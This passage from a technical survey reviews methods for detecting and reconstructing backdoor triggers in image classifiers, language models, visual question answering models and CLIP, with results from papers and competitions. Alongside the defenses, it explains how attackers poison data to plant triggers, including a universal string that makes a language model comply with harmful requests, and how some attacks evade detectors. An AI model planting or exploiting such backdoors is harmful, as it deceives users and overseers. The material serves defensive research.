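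In their main results, this search restored accuracy to 94.3%, slightly above what the real trigger achieves. The recovered trigger had a mask norm of 3.7, while the owner's trigger covered nine pixels. The search was less successful on a dataset with 200 classes, restoring accuracy to 14% on one network, compared with 53% for the real trigger, and to 48% on a larger network, compared with 57%.

On CIFAR-10, then, the optimizer could find a working trigger, and Neural Cleanse had failed because it searched for the wrong behavior. Whoever ran the successful search knew exactly what the backdoor did, which someone auditing an unfamiliar model usually doesn't.

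Yang and colleagues then strengthened the lock by training the model with heavy random noise. On CIFAR-10, the trigger found by the tailored search gave 14.2% accuracy, no better than using no trigger. But accuracy with the real trigger also fell, from 94% to 78%, and on traffic signs it fell from 99% to 63%. An attacker trying to pass off a backdoored model as a good one could rarely accept such a loss.

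The hardened lock comes with a mathematical guarantee that no sufficiently small change to an image will alter the prediction. The guarantee doesn't rule out a successful search, because the owner's trigger does alter predictions and so must be larger than the changes the guarantee covers. A thief can search for changes that large too.

Defenders can also look for evidence in the weights. Xu, Koffas and colleagues tested 12 existing attacks against defenses that repair a model by removing suspicious neurons or retraining it. Every attack failed against at least one of these defenses on CIFAR-10. The average success rate of one source-specific attack, whose trigger varied with the image, fell from 90% to between 1% and 2% with little loss of accuracy, but it stayed at 64% on a 200-class subset of ImageNet. They also designed an invisible noise attack to survive such repairs, and it still succeeded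 more than 90% of the time on CIFAR-10 at its highest poisoning rate.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Cryptographers have asked whether an attacker could make a backdoor impossible to detect in practice, whatever method the defender uses. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves two main results, which depend on how much of the model the defender can see.

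The first assumes that the defender can only submit inputs and observe outputs, and that secure digital signatures exist. A digital signature is a string that anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The backdoored model activates only when fine details of the input encode a valid signature for the rest of it. Finding any input on which this model differs from the clean one would mean forging a signature, which no efficient method can do. This is the extreme case of a narrow basin, because a nearly correct signature has no effect. The trigger also differs from one input to the next, so one working example doesn't help the defender make another.

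A defender with the weights could look for the part of the network that checks signatures, but this isn't always easy for people. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (Childress, Collyer and Knapp, 2025), a survey of backdoors built into a network's structure, cites a study in which only 37% of professional reviewers noticed the added part. In the same study, a structural backdoor still succeeded 96.2% of the time after the researchers reset all the weights and retrained the network on clean data, while the success rate of an ordinary backdoor fell below 2%.

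Goldwasser and colleagues' second result applies even when the defender sees the weights and the training data, but it covers a much narrower kind of model, mainly those trained with random Fourier features. In this method, the trainer draws a large set of random features, leaves them fixed and trains only a final layer on top of them. The attacker uses honest data and the normal training procedure but secretly draws the features from a different distribution. If a certain problem related to lattice-based cryptography is hard, no efficient test can distinguish the altered features from honest ones.

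Childress and colleagues summarize this work as showing that "even full model access may not enable reliable detection." That is true of the models in the second result, but the proof doesn't extend to a deep network in which every layer is trained. Goldwasser and colleagues also show that a user can sometimes neutralize a backdoor without finding it, by averaging the model's answers over noisy copies of each input. This works if the correct answer changes only gradually between similar inputs.

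*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues, 2024) extends undetectability to deep networks. It assumes that the supplier scrambles the network before delivery using indistinguishability obfuscation, which rewrites programs so that no efficient test can distinguish which of two equivalent programs of the same size was the original. Even a defender who has all the weights of the scrambled network can't tell whether it contains a backdoor.

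The comparison is between a scrambled honest network and a scrambled backdoored one. A supplier might scramble a network for a legitimate reason, such as protecting trade secrets, but a user who expected an ordinary network would notice the difference. Known methods for this kind of scrambling have also been far too slow for large networks. The result rules out a detector that works on every possible network, but it doesn't show that ordinary training on poisoned images produces an undetectable backdoor. GRASP and BELT are more relevant to networks trained in the usual way, although the evidence for them is experimental and covers particular detectors.

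### When defense is provably possible

In *Backdoor Defense, Learnability and Obfuscation*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) instead ask when a defender is sure to succeed. In their game, the trigger is a single input chosen at random. The attacker must change the function's output on that input while leaving it the same on all but a small share $\varepsilon$ of other inputs. The defender then receives either the original function with an ordinary random input or the altered function with the trigger, and has to say which. Choosing the trigger at random is essential because it prevents the attacker from preparing a function with a convenient weak point.

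If computing time is unlimited, the outcome depends on the VC dimension $d$ of the class of functions, which is the size of the largest set of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible way. The defender can win reliably if $\varepsilon$ is much smaller than $1/d$. To do so, the defender labels many random inputs with the received function and finds other functions in the class that agree with those labels. A vote among them gives the likely original answer for the suspicious input, which the defender compares with the received function's answer.

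A defender with limited computing time can still win if the functions belong to a class that an efficient algorithm can learn from examples. Some classes, such as decision trees, are easier to defend than to learn. For the much larger class of all reasonably small circuits, Christiano and colleagues show that efficient defense is impossible if indistinguishability obfuscation exists.

These results offer little reassurance about large networks. VC dimension generally grows at least as fast as the number of weights, so for a network with ten million weights, the first guarantee covers only backdoors that affect far fewer than one input in ten million. The defender in this game also has an easier task than someone using trigger inversion, because they only have to recognize a trigger when it arrives. Real attackers don't have to accept a random trigger either. They can choose one, such as a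 yellow square, because it suits the network they are attacking.

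## Triggers in text and triggers split between text and image

Words can't be changed in small steps the way pixels can, so a search for a planted phrase needs another way to use the gradient. A dual-key trigger has an image part and a text part, and a search for one has to find both parts together.

### Why words are harder to search than pixels

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It looks up each token in a table to get its embedding, a list of numbers the network can calculate with. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows $32{,}000^5$, or about $3.4 \times 10^{22}$, sequences of five tokens. Testing all of them at a million per second would take about a billion years.

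The loss has a gradient with respect to the embeddings but not the choice of tokens, because a table lookup isn't a smooth operation. A defender can optimize an embedding directly, but the result rarely matches a real word's embedding. *PICCOLO* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from TrojAI's sixth round, a model whose planted trigger was the word "immensity." Optimization produced an embedding that changed the model's answer on all 20 test sentences. The real word with the closest embedding was "lankan," which had an attack success rate of 25%.

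Trigger length is another difficulty. On images, Neural Cleanse can start with a large mask and shrink it gradually, but a text trigger can't shrink gradually from seven words to six. Starting with a long sequence causes false alarms, because enough well-chosen words will push even a clean model toward almost any class.

Single words can also be natural triggers, which work without anyone planting them. In a classifier that labels reviews as positive or negative, the word "magnificent" makes the label "positive" more likely.

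### Giving every word a probability

PICCOLO replaces the choice of a word with a list of probabilities, one for each word in its vocabulary. If word $j$ has probability $p_j$ and embedding $e_j$, the model receives the blend

$$e = \sum_j p_j e_j$$

For an ordinary word, one probability is 1 and the rest are 0, so the model works as before. For an unknown trigger word, gradient descent can adjust the probabilities by small amounts.

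The formula is simplified, because one word may consist of several tokens. "Immensity" has three: "im," "men" and "sity." An earlier method, GBDA, gives each token position its own probabilities. On the "immensity" model it returned "im," "van" and "duty," which had an attack success rate of 70%, compared with 100% for the planted trigger. PICCOLO assigns probabilities to whole words, so raising the probability of "immensity" raises all three of its tokens together. When Liu and colleagues used separate tokens instead, accuracy on the sixth round's test models fell from 91% to 82%. But PICCOLO's vocabulary has only 7,000 common words, and it can't return a trigger word that isn't among them.

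Long triggers remain hard to reconstruct. One TrojAI model had the trigger "discern knew regardlessly commentator ceaseless judgements belief." Three of these words, "discern," "belief" and "commentator," were enough to activate the backdoor, but the search ranked "commentator" only 330th. Testing every set of three words from the top 330 would take about 5.9 million trials, even ignoring word order.

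PICCOLO can flag a model without finding a complete trigger. For each likely trigger word, it trains a linear classifier to predict, from the model's internal summary of a sentence, whether the sentence contains that word. The classifier's weights show which parts of the summary record the word's presence. PICCOLO then measures how strongly each part affects the target class's score. If these effects closely match the weights, the model is using the word to choose the class, and PICCOLO reports a backdoor.

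Liu and colleagues tested PICCOLO on 3,839 models, about half of them backdoored. Its AUC was about 0.9, compared with 0.70 for GBDA and 0.53 for T-Miner, which trains a text generator to produce triggers. A defender alerted this way may have only a few suspicious words and no working trigger to test on new sentences.

### Lowering the temperature

A model learns from real words only, so its behavior on a blend of thousands of words is largely accidental, and PICCOLO's probabilities don't fix this. *Constrained Optimization with Dynamic Bound-scaling for Effective NLP Backdoor Defense* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which direct optimization found blends with extremely small losses for both a backdoored and a clean sentiment classifier. A defender who relied on those losses would wrongly conclude that the clean model had a backdoor.

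Their method, DBS, gradually forces the blend to become a single token. The optimizer adjusts a number $w_j$ for each token, and a softmax function turns these numbers into probabilities:

$$p_j = \frac{\exp(w_j/\lambda)}{\sum_k \exp(w_k/\lambda)}$$

Here $\lambda$ is the temperature. Suppose there are only three tokens, with $w$ equal to 2, 1 and 0. At a temperature of 2, their probabilities are 51%, 31% and 19%. At 1, they are 67%, 24% and 9%. At 0.25, the first token has 98%, so the blend is nearly a real token.

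DBS starts with a high temperature, which makes the loss smoother. Starting at a low temperature doesn't work well because the loss then has many steep peaks, and the search gets stuck on tokens that don't activate the backdoor. After a fixed number of steps, DBS checks whether the loss is below a set bound. If so, it halves the temperature and continues from the same point. If not, it multiplies the temperature by five, up to a maximum of 2, adds random noise to the $w_j$ and tries again.

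The defender can backtrack in this way because, unlike in most optimization problems, they know roughly what loss a successful result should have. The planted trigger should have a very small loss at every temperature, so a result with a larger loss must be a dead end.

DBS classified between 90.5% and 97.5% of models correctly on each set from TrojAI's sixth, seventh and eighth rounds. The models judged sentiment, labeled names in text or answered questions by selecting part of a passage. Shen and colleagues used the recovered triggers to repair 60 backdoored models. The planted triggers' average success rates fell from at least 96% to between 3% and 9%, although substitute triggers could still have worked.

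Two other attacks had no fixed trigger phrase. One rewrote sentences to give them a certain structure, such as an opening clause beginning "when you," and the other replaced certain words with synonyms. DBS separated the backdoored models from clean ones with 95% and 100% accuracy, using a threshold that suited these models. No single sequence of tokens can reproduce either trigger, so DBS must have found substitute triggers.

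Shen and colleagues also tried to defeat their own method by training models so that the planted trigger didn't produce a very small loss. At the strongest setting, DBS's accuracy dropped to 55–65%, but the attack success rate also dropped, to 43–53%. An attack called SOS gave the attacker a better trade-off. It trains the model to ignore incomplete versions of the trigger phrase, much as BELT does with near-copies of a patch. DBS's accuracy on SOS models was 87.5%, again with a threshold chosen for those models.

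### Swapping one token at a time

The other main approach keeps real tokens throughout and uses the gradient only to choose which swaps to try. Maloyan, Verma and colleagues (2024), in *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models*, describe several such methods. An early one, Universal Adversarial Triggers, begins with a meaningless sequence such as "the the the." For a token with embedding $e$, it estimates how much the loss would change if another token with embedding $e'$ took its place:

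$$\text{estimated change} = (e' - e) \cdot \nabla_e L$$

With a five-token trigger and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 160,000 possible single-token swaps. The program can estimate the loss for all of them from one gradient calculation, then make the swap with the lowest estimate.

The estimate assumes that the loss changes linearly between the two embeddings, which may be far apart. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) therefore uses the estimates only to shortlist the most promising replacements for each position. It then picks some of them at random, runs the model on each one and keeps the swap with the lowest actual loss.

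On the TrojAI models that Shen and colleagues used, Universal Adversarial Triggers had accuracies between 78% and 90%, lower than DBS on every set. They attribute this to misleading estimates, which made the loss jump up and down during the search. Their comparison didn't include GCG.

### Excluding words that naturally fit the target

None of these searches has a built-in way to tell "magnificent" from a planted trigger. A defender could remove positive words from the vocabulary before searching for triggers that produce "positive," but a good list may not exist for every subject. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Inverting Trojans in LLMs*, penalize such words automatically. For a candidate trigger $z$ and target class $t$, they minimize

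$$L_t(z) = M_t(z) + \lambda K_t(z)$$

$M_t(z)$ is low when adding $z$ to reviews from the other class makes the model classify them as $t$ with high confidence. $K_t(z)$ is the average similarity between the model's internal response to $z$ alone and its response to clean reviews of class $t$. A word like "magnificent" produces much the same response as a positive review, so it gets a large penalty, but a neutral planted phrase should not. The constant $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty.

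The search needs no gradient. It scores every token, keeps the best 20, adds a second token to each in every possible order, keeps the best 20 pairs and then extends these to triples in the same way. With 30,000 tokens, it scores at most about 4.8 million candidates, compared with 27 trillion possible triples.

Li and colleagues planted the phrase "Tell me seriously" in five copies of a small language model, FLAN-T5 small, and trained five others on clean data. The word "seriously" was among the five highest-ranked single tokens in every backdoored model. They list the best token triples for two of the models, and the whole phrase ranked first in one and second in the other. The method also separated the five correct pairs of backdoored model and target class from the other 15 model-class pairs.

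The penalty isn't perfect. "Relief" and the Romanian word *sănătos* ("healthy") also ranked near the top as single tokens, even though Li and colleagues had first removed about 3,000 tokens for each class with an ordinary blacklist. The experiment also covers only one phrase, two classes and ten versions of one model. Building the phrase up word by word worked because "seriously" had some effect on its own. If an attacker trained the model to respond only to the complete phrase, as SOS does, the first step might discard every word in it.

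### Competitions to find planted text

A defender checking a model that writes text may not know what output to aim for. The Trojan Detection Challenge 2023 removed this difficulty by giving entrants all the target strings. Each of its language models had 1,000 planted triggers, ten for each of 100 targets. Entrants also received the triggers for 20 of the targets and had to find those for the other 80. They could use up to two days of computing on one A100 graphics processor, or the equivalent.

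The organizers scored the entries in two ways. Recall measured how closely the submitted triggers matched the planted ones. If $P$ is the set of planted triggers for one target and $S$ the set of submitted ones, then the recall for that target is

$$R = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p \in P} \max_{s \in S} \text{BLEU}(s, p)$$

The second score, the reverse-engineered attack success rate, used BLEU to compare the model's output with the target string. BLEU measures the overlap between two texts, from 0 for none to 1 for an exact match.

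*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that many entrants came close to 1.0 on the second score, but the best recall was about 0.17. Submitting random sentences similar to the known triggers gave a recall of about 0.14, because some words matched by chance. The entrants could make the models produce almost any of the targets but learned almost nothing about the triggers the organizers had planted.

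These results are for fairly small models (1.4 billion and 6.9 billion parameters), and BLEU gives no credit for paraphrases. Still, a gap this large is strong evidence that, in text, finding a trigger that works and finding the planted trigger are different tasks. It also shows that a working trigger proves little when the target is a known string. Maloyan and colleagues call the triggers that nobody planted "unintended," and had no reliable way to distinguish them from the planted ones. One possible clue was that starting from a known trigger for one target could greatly speed up the search for another target's trigger.

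In a 2024 competition, the target was a type of behavior, compliance with harmful requests, and entrants had to find the secret strings that triggered it in several language models. *Competition Report* (Rando, Croce and colleagues, 2024) explains that an attacker can plant such a string by tampering with the data for a model's safety training. Adding the string to any prompt then makes the model comply with harmful requests that it would otherwise refuse. The string works like a universal "sudo", the command that on many computers runs another command with an administrator's powers. An ordinary jailbreak that worked on every prompt would have much the same effect, so getting harmful answers doesn't show that a string was the planted one.

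### Searching for the target sentence

Outside a competition, the defender is not given the target. A seven-token target from a vocabulary of 32,000 could be any of $3.4 \times 10^{31}$ sequences, and the defender would need a separate trigger search for each.

Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *BAIT*, first tried to optimize the trigger and the target together. Their search adjusts a trigger until the model gives the same next token on many different prompts, adds that token to the target and repeats. Each new token makes the task harder, because the trigger must still produce all the earlier ones. In one test, they planted the trigger "Thunder rolls across the sky" in a LLaMA2-7B model and ran four search methods, including DBS and GCG. The losses fluctuated and were still around 4.5 after 1,000 steps, while the planted trigger and target had a loss of 0.1.

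BAIT searches only for the target sentence, not the trigger. This works because the model sees the target many times during training and learns to predict each token from the ones before it. It learns to produce the sentence after the trigger, but also to complete the sentence from its first few words.

Suppose 1% of the training replies are a planted sentence beginning with "Click," and only 1 in 10,000 of the other replies begins with that word. Then about 99% of replies that begin with "Click" are the planted sentence. A model that has learned this pattern will tend to complete the planted sentence after "Click" even when the prompt has no trigger.

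Shen and colleagues derive an approximate lower bound for this effect. Let $Q(t)$ be the average probability of the target's token number $t$, given the target tokens before it and an arbitrary prompt. Then

$$Q(t) \gtrsim \frac{\varepsilon\,\alpha^{2t/m}}{\varepsilon\,\alpha^{(t-1)/m} + (1-\varepsilon)\dfrac{1-\beta^{1/m}}{|V|-1}}$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the share of poisoned training examples, $m$ is the length of the target and $|V|$ is the size of the vocabulary. On poisoned examples, the model gives the whole target an average probability of $\alpha$, and on clean examples it gives the correct reply an average probability of $\beta$. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, $\alpha = 0.8$, $\beta = 0.15$ and $m = 10$, the bound is at least 0.78 for every token after the first.

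The bound depends on the second term in the denominator being tiny, which means clean replies must rarely start like the target. That is a reasonable assumption for "Click" but less so for "We." In the earlier example, if 2% of the clean replies began with "We," a planted sentence that also began with "We" would account for only 34% of the replies starting with that word. The planted sentence would stand out only after another word or two.

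BAIT tries every token in the vocabulary as the first token of the target. It starts the model's reply to each of 20 clean prompts with that token, averages the next-token probabilities across the prompts and picks the most likely token. It repeats this to build a sentence. The averages should stay high if the first token begins a planted target. Otherwise they are usually low, because the continuations depend on the prompts. The average probability along the sentence is its Q-score, and BAIT reports a backdoor if any sentence scores above 0.9.

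Always choosing the most likely token can fail with so few prompts. In one model, the target was "We have kidnapped you and are holding you captive." After "We," the average probability was 0.26 for "are" and 0.17 for "have," so the search chose "are" and produced a harmless sentence about hiring a web developer, with a Q-score of only 0.37. With 300 prompts, the estimate for "have" settled at 0.68. To avoid needing so many prompts, BAIT looks one step further ahead when several tokens seem plausible. If the probabilities are spread over many tokens, it stops extending that sentence and moves to the next first token.

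Shen and colleagues tested BAIT on 153 language models with six kinds of backdoor. Its average AUC was 0.98, compared with 0.61 for five trigger searches they had adapted to look for trigger and target together. BAIT had an AUC of 1.00 in TrojAI's nineteenth round. It needs only the probabilities of the model's output tokens, so Shen and colleagues could also run it on three closed OpenAI models they had backdoored through the company's fine-tuning service.

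Many of the test models had composite triggers, which the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* describes as pairs of short sentences that activate the backdoor only when both are present. Splitting a trigger this way doesn't affect BAIT's search, which never needs the trigger. Wang, Zhang and colleagues found that backdoored models generate the target with unusually high and steady confidence, a similar effect that they call "sequence lock".

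BAIT recovers the sentence the attacker wanted the model to output, so a defender can see what the attack would do but not which prompts would set it off. The method also depends on the target being nearly the same every time. A backdoor that makes a model write insecure code might not meet this condition, because the same security flaw can take many forms. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026) describes a scanner that works without a known trigger or target, by getting the model to leak poisoned training data it has memorized.

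### A trigger in two parts

A visual question answering model gives a short answer to a written question about a photograph. In *Dual-Key Multimodal Backdoors for Visual Question Answering*, Walmer, Sikka and colleagues (2021) planted dual-key triggers in such models, with one part in the image and the other in the question. In their main example, the image has a small colored patch at its center and the question begins with the word "consider." The model answers "wallet" to any image and question when both parts are present, and answers normally when only one is. A dual-key trigger is less likely to appear by accident, so users are less likely to discover it.

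If every poisoned example has both the patch and the word, the model usually learns to react to the word and ignore the patch. To make the model require both, Walmer and colleagues divided the poisoned examples into three equal groups. The first had both parts and the answer "wallet." The second had only the patch, the third had only the word, and both of these groups kept their correct answers.

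The patch was harder for the models to learn because an object detector processes the photograph first. It finds 36 regions of interest and describes each with a list of features, and the rest of the model receives only those features. Walmer and colleagues assumed that the detector came from a trusted source and that the attacker couldn't change it. The detector's features might not capture a plain colored square. With such squares, the full trigger succeeded up to 80% of the time on average, but the word alone also worked on nearly 30% of questions.

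Patches optimized to make the detector report a particular object and attribute worked better. One optimized for "purple flowers" raised the success rate to 98.3%, while the trigger word alone worked only 1.1% of the time. The attacker had to poison just 1% of the training data.

Walmer and colleagues also built TrojVQA, a collection of 840 models for testing detectors. It has 240 models with dual-key backdoors, 240 clean models and 360 with a trigger in only the image or only the question. Weight analysis did little better than chance at detecting any of the backdoors, with an AUC between 0.53 and 0.61.

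### Why searching one input gets no signal

A simple formula shows the problem for trigger inversion. Let $v$ be the strength of the image part and $t$ the strength of the text part, each from 0 to 1, and let the target's score be

$$s = a\,v\,t$$

where $a$ is a constant. The slopes are

$$\frac{\partial s}{\partial v} = a\,t, \qquad \frac{\partial s}{\partial t} = a\,v$$

A search over images alone uses ordinary questions, so $t = 0$ and the slope for $v$ is zero everywhere. Even a perfect copy of the planted patch would leave the score at zero. A search over text alone fails in the same way, because $v = 0$.

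Searching both inputs solves this only if neither part starts at exactly zero. Suppose $a$ is 10, both parts start at 0.1 and the step size is 0.1. Both slopes are 1, so each part rises to 0.2. The slopes are now 2, and the next two steps raise each part to 0.4 and then 0.8. The score rises from 0.1 to 6.4 in three steps because increasing each part increases the slope for the other.

Real models don't follow the formula exactly. For example, the models with plain squares sometimes responded to the word alone, so a search over one input may get a weak signal. It may also find a natural trigger.

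### TIJO's joint search

In *TIJO*, Sur, Sikka and colleagues (2023) search for both parts of the trigger together. They first considered optimizing a patch in the photograph along with a word in the question, but the object detector might not select any region containing the patch. Even when they forced it to include one, it didn't preserve useful features from a random starting patch, so the gradient almost vanished.

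TIJO therefore skips the pixels and searches in the detector's output. Let $D(x)$ be the features of image $x$ and $q$ the question. For a suspected answer $y$, TIJO looks for a word $z$ and a list of feature changes $\delta$ that minimize the average loss:

$$\min_{z,\,\delta} \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L\big(f(z \oplus q_i,\; D(x_i) + \delta),\; y\big)$$

Here $z \oplus q_i$ means putting the word at the start of the question. TIJO adds the same $\delta$ to the features of all 36 regions. It starts with random values for $\delta$ and a fixed initial word. At each of 15 steps, it adjusts $\delta$ by gradient descent and replaces the word using the same estimate as Universal Adversarial Triggers.

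The defender doesn't know the target answer, so TIJO repeats the search for every answer the model can give and keeps the one with the lowest loss. A simple classifier, trained on models labeled clean or backdoored, then turns that loss into a score.

These are the AUC scores on TrojVQA. TABOR refines Neural Cleanse, and the dashes mark tests that Sur and colleagues didn't run.

| Planted trigger | DBS | Neural Cleanse | TABOR | TIJO, text only | TIJO, image only | TIJO, both |
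|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word only | 0.89 | – | – | 0.98 | 0.52 | 0.98 |
| Plain patch only | – | 0.59 | 0.98 | 0.39 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Optimized patch only | – | 0.71 | 0.99 | 0.40 | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| Word and plain patch | 0.46 | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.41 | 0.70 | 0.97 |
| Word and optimized patch | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.43 | 0.57 | 0.86 |
| All dual-key models | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.67 | 0.92 |

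Sur and colleagues summarize the improvement on dual-key triggers as a rise in AUC from 0.6, the score for weight analysis, to 0.92. Earlier trigger searches scored only 0.48 to 0.50, no better than guessing. TABOR found nearly all the single patches, which shows that it can search these images, so its failure on dual-key models comes from the missing word.

TIJO's versions give the cleanest comparison because they differ only in which inputs they search. On dual-key models, searching the text alone gave 0.46, searching the image features alone gave 0.67, and searching both gave 0.92. The image-only search did better than the simple formula predicts. Sur and colleagues suggest this happened because some model designs were poorly suited to dual-key triggers, so the backdoor still affected the loss when the word was missing.

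### What TIJO recovers

In models whose only trigger was a word, TIJO's text search returned the exact planted word 95% of the time. In dual-key models, the joint search did so 76% of the time. Some misses were close, such as "disease" for "diseases" or "horrifying" for "terrifying." Others had no obvious connection to the planted word, such as "nasa" for "stool."

Recovering the patch was much harder. Sur and colleagues tried to create image patches that would produce the feature changes TIJO had found. Some resembled the planted patches, but most had an attack success rate near zero when placed on real photographs. Even for the model design where this worked best, the average success rate for dual-key triggers was only 24% to 27%. A feature change across all 36 regions may not match anything that could appear in a picture, just as an embedding may not match any word.

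This freedom also produces natural triggers. Some clean models had losses close to zero, and three of the ten model designs were especially prone to this. For dual-key models, the recovered trigger's attack success rate gave an AUC of only 0.53 as a detection score, because many feature changes could force an answer in clean models too. The loss was more informative because it also reflects how confidently the model gives the answer.

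At the best threshold, TIJO classified about 86% of the models correctly when half had dual-key backdoors. If its error rate were the same for clean and backdoored models, and 1 model in 100 had a backdoor, only about 6% of the models it flagged would be backdoored.

### What the joint search takes for granted

TIJO assumes that a separate, trusted detector turns each image into features and that the backdoor lies in the part of the model after the detector. Its search begins at the detector's output, so if an attacker also tampered with the detector, the search could miss how the patch takes effect. The features must also have the same form for every image so that one set of changes can apply to all of them.

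It also needs a complete list of possible answers, which is available here because this kind of question-answering model chooses from a fixed set. The search takes more computation as the list grows.

TIJO's text search covers only one word at the start of the question, which is how Walmer and colleagues planted their text triggers. Several of the same researchers developed both the attack and TIJO, and there was no other public collection of backdoored multimodal models to test it on. A longer phrase would be harder to find because there are many more word combinations to search. Sur and colleagues left adaptive attacks for later work, so the 0.92 applies only to attackers who did not try to evade a joint search.

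## Searching contrastive image-text models

TIJO could try every possible answer because the models it examined chose from a fixed list. With a contrastive model such as CLIP, the user writes the captions, so the attacker's target is a location in the embedding space that images and texts share.

### A target without a class

CLIP compares the vectors of an image and a caption by cosine similarity, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. It then turns the similarities to all the user's captions into probabilities with a softmax, as DBS does for tokens, at a temperature low enough to magnify small differences. The similarities are modest. In one backdoored model that *InverTune* examines, a similarity of about 0.24 between images with the trigger and the target caption was enough to decide the prediction, because the images' similarities to other captions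 were between 0.04 and 0.14.

To plant such a backdoor, the attacker trains the image encoder to move any image with the trigger toward the target text. *SEER*, a 2024 paper by Zhu, Ning and colleagues, gives the example of a small square paired with captions that mention airplanes. Any system that uses the encoder inherits the backdoor. When the square is added to an image of a bus, a classifier labels the image "airplane" and a captioning program describes an airplane.

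A defender could guess a caption and run Neural Cleanse on it, but the number of possible captions is unlimited. Zhu and colleagues found that testing even the 1,000 ImageNet class names took more than ten hours.

### Searching without a caption

DECREE, a method from 2023, checks an image encoder without any captions or knowledge of the task it will be used for. A trigger that sends every image to the same target makes the images' vectors nearly identical, whatever the target is, so DECREE searches for a small patch with this effect. The version that Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues (2026) ran in *Poison-then-Hide* shrinks the patch while trying to keep the average similarity between patched images at 0.99 or more, and reports a backdoor if the mask's average value is below 0.1. Like Neural Cleanse, DECREE assumes that the trigger is small. It gives the defender a patch but does not identify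 the target.

SEER searches for both. It uses Neural Cleanse's mask $m$ and pattern, and adds a vector $F$ that stands for the unknown target text. It then minimizes

$$(1 - S) + \lambda_1 \lVert m \rVert_1 + \lambda_2 \lVert F - F_0 \rVert_2$$

where $S$ is the average similarity between the patched images and $F$. The starting point $F_0$ is the average vector of the 49,152 entries in CLIP's vocabulary, and the last term keeps $F$ from moving too far away from it. Zhu and colleagues found that random starting points often got the search stuck.

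At each step, SEER ranks the vocabulary by similarity to $F$. In a model with the target "airplanes," that word rose from 34,662nd place to first after one iteration, and related words filled much of the top 20. In the clean version of the model, the leading words had little in common and kept changing.

SEER's decision rule uses only $S$ and flags a model if $-\log(1-S)$ is above 3, which means a similarity above 0.95. Zhu and colleagues tested five combinations of attack, network and task, with ten backdoored and ten clean models for each. SEER detected 46 of the 50 backdoored models, identified the right target text in 45 and flagged none of the clean ones. Zero false alarms in 50 clean models is still compatible with a false alarm rate of almost 6%.

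The margin between clean and backdoored models was also narrow. In the five tests, the average scores correspond to similarities of 0.81 to 0.93 for clean models and 0.96 to 0.99 for backdoored ones. Similarity is fairly high in any model because the search can adjust both the patch and the vector freely. The final $F$ is probably not very close to the target text's vector, since real triggered images had a similarity of only 0.24 to their target caption in the *InverTune* example. SEER can still identify the target as long as $F$ is closer to that word than to any other word in the vocabulary.

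### Finding the target from the model's mistakes

*InverTune* first appeared in June 2025, and its developers presented a fuller version at the NDSS security conference in February 2026. Its first step is to identify the attacker's target class. It optimizes a universal adversarial perturbation that pushes images away from their correct captions without specifying where they should go. In a backdoored model, the easiest way to do this should be to push them toward the attacker's target. InverTune compares how often the model predicts each class before and after the perturbation is added, and picks the class with the largest increase. On a model with the target "mushroom," that class's share of predictions rose by 97 percentage points. The next largest increase was 2 points, for "agaric," a kind of mushroom.

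The developers also offer a proof that the perturbation will lead to the target. The proof is weaker evidence than the experiments because it assumes that moving toward the target is the most efficient way to change any image's vector, which is most of what the developers need to prove.

In the second step, InverTune optimizes a mask and pattern that pull images toward the target caption and away from the others. It penalizes large masks, visible changes to the image and large shifts in the image's vector. Across six attacks, the recovered triggers succeeded 76% to 91% of the time, 4 to 9 percentage points less often than the planted ones. One of the six attacks used a warp, which a mask and pattern can't reproduce, so InverTune must have found a substitute trigger there.

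In the third step, InverTune repairs the model by comparing its activations with and without the recovered trigger and retraining only the neurons that differ most. This reduced the success rate of the strongest attack from 98.4% to 0.5%, while accuracy on ImageNet fell from 58.3% to 55.3%. Replacing the recovered trigger with the universal perturbation from the first step left the attack's success rate at 54%, and replacing it with ordinary adversarial examples aimed at "mushroom" left it at 33%. The recovered trigger therefore contains information about the backdoor that these alternatives lack.

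The repair depends on finding the right target. The developers tested this by deliberately giving InverTune other classes for the mushroom model:

| Class used for the repair | Attack success rate afterward |
|---|---|
| Mushroom (correct) | 0.5% |
| Agaric | 1.0% |
| Maillot | 49% |
| Cardigan | 58% |
| Bee | 79% |

InverTune looks for the target among the 1,000 ImageNet classes. Its developers argue that a target outside this list would usually have a similar class on it, such as agaric for mushroom. That seems reasonable for everyday objects but less so for a slogan or a person's name. The first step also returns a class for any model, whether clean or backdoored. The main results don't include a false alarm rate because they are about repairing models known to have backdoors.

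### A backdoor outside the encoders

A company that wants to adapt CLIP to its own images can pay an outside service to do it by prompt tuning. The service leaves the encoders unchanged and trains only a small added network, which generates a few vectors from each image's vector. These generated vectors replace the fixed phrase, such as "a photo of a," that would otherwise accompany each class name.

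*CLIP-Inspector* is a 2026 method for checking what the service delivers. The main attack it considers, BadCLIP, trains the small network together with faint noise that covers the whole image. The noise barely moves the image's vector, but it sharply changes the small network's output, which shifts the text vectors until the target class is the closest match. A defender who checks the encoders will find nothing wrong with them. The strongest attack in the *InverTune* tests is also called BadCLIP, but it is a different method that retrains the image encoder.

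The defender needs the model's weights, a list of possible target classes and 1,000 unlabeled images that don't belong to any of those classes. For each class $c$, CLIP-Inspector looks for one perturbation $\delta$ that solves

$$\min_\delta \; -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\, l_c(x_i+\delta) - \max_{c' \ne c} l_{c'}(x_i+\delta) \Big] \quad \text{with} \quad \lVert \delta \rVert_\infty \le \frac{4}{255}$$

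Here $l_c$ is the image's similarity to class $c$. The constraint lets every pixel change, but no color value may change by more than 4 out of 255. It replaces the penalty on mask size, so a trigger can spread over the whole image without penalty.

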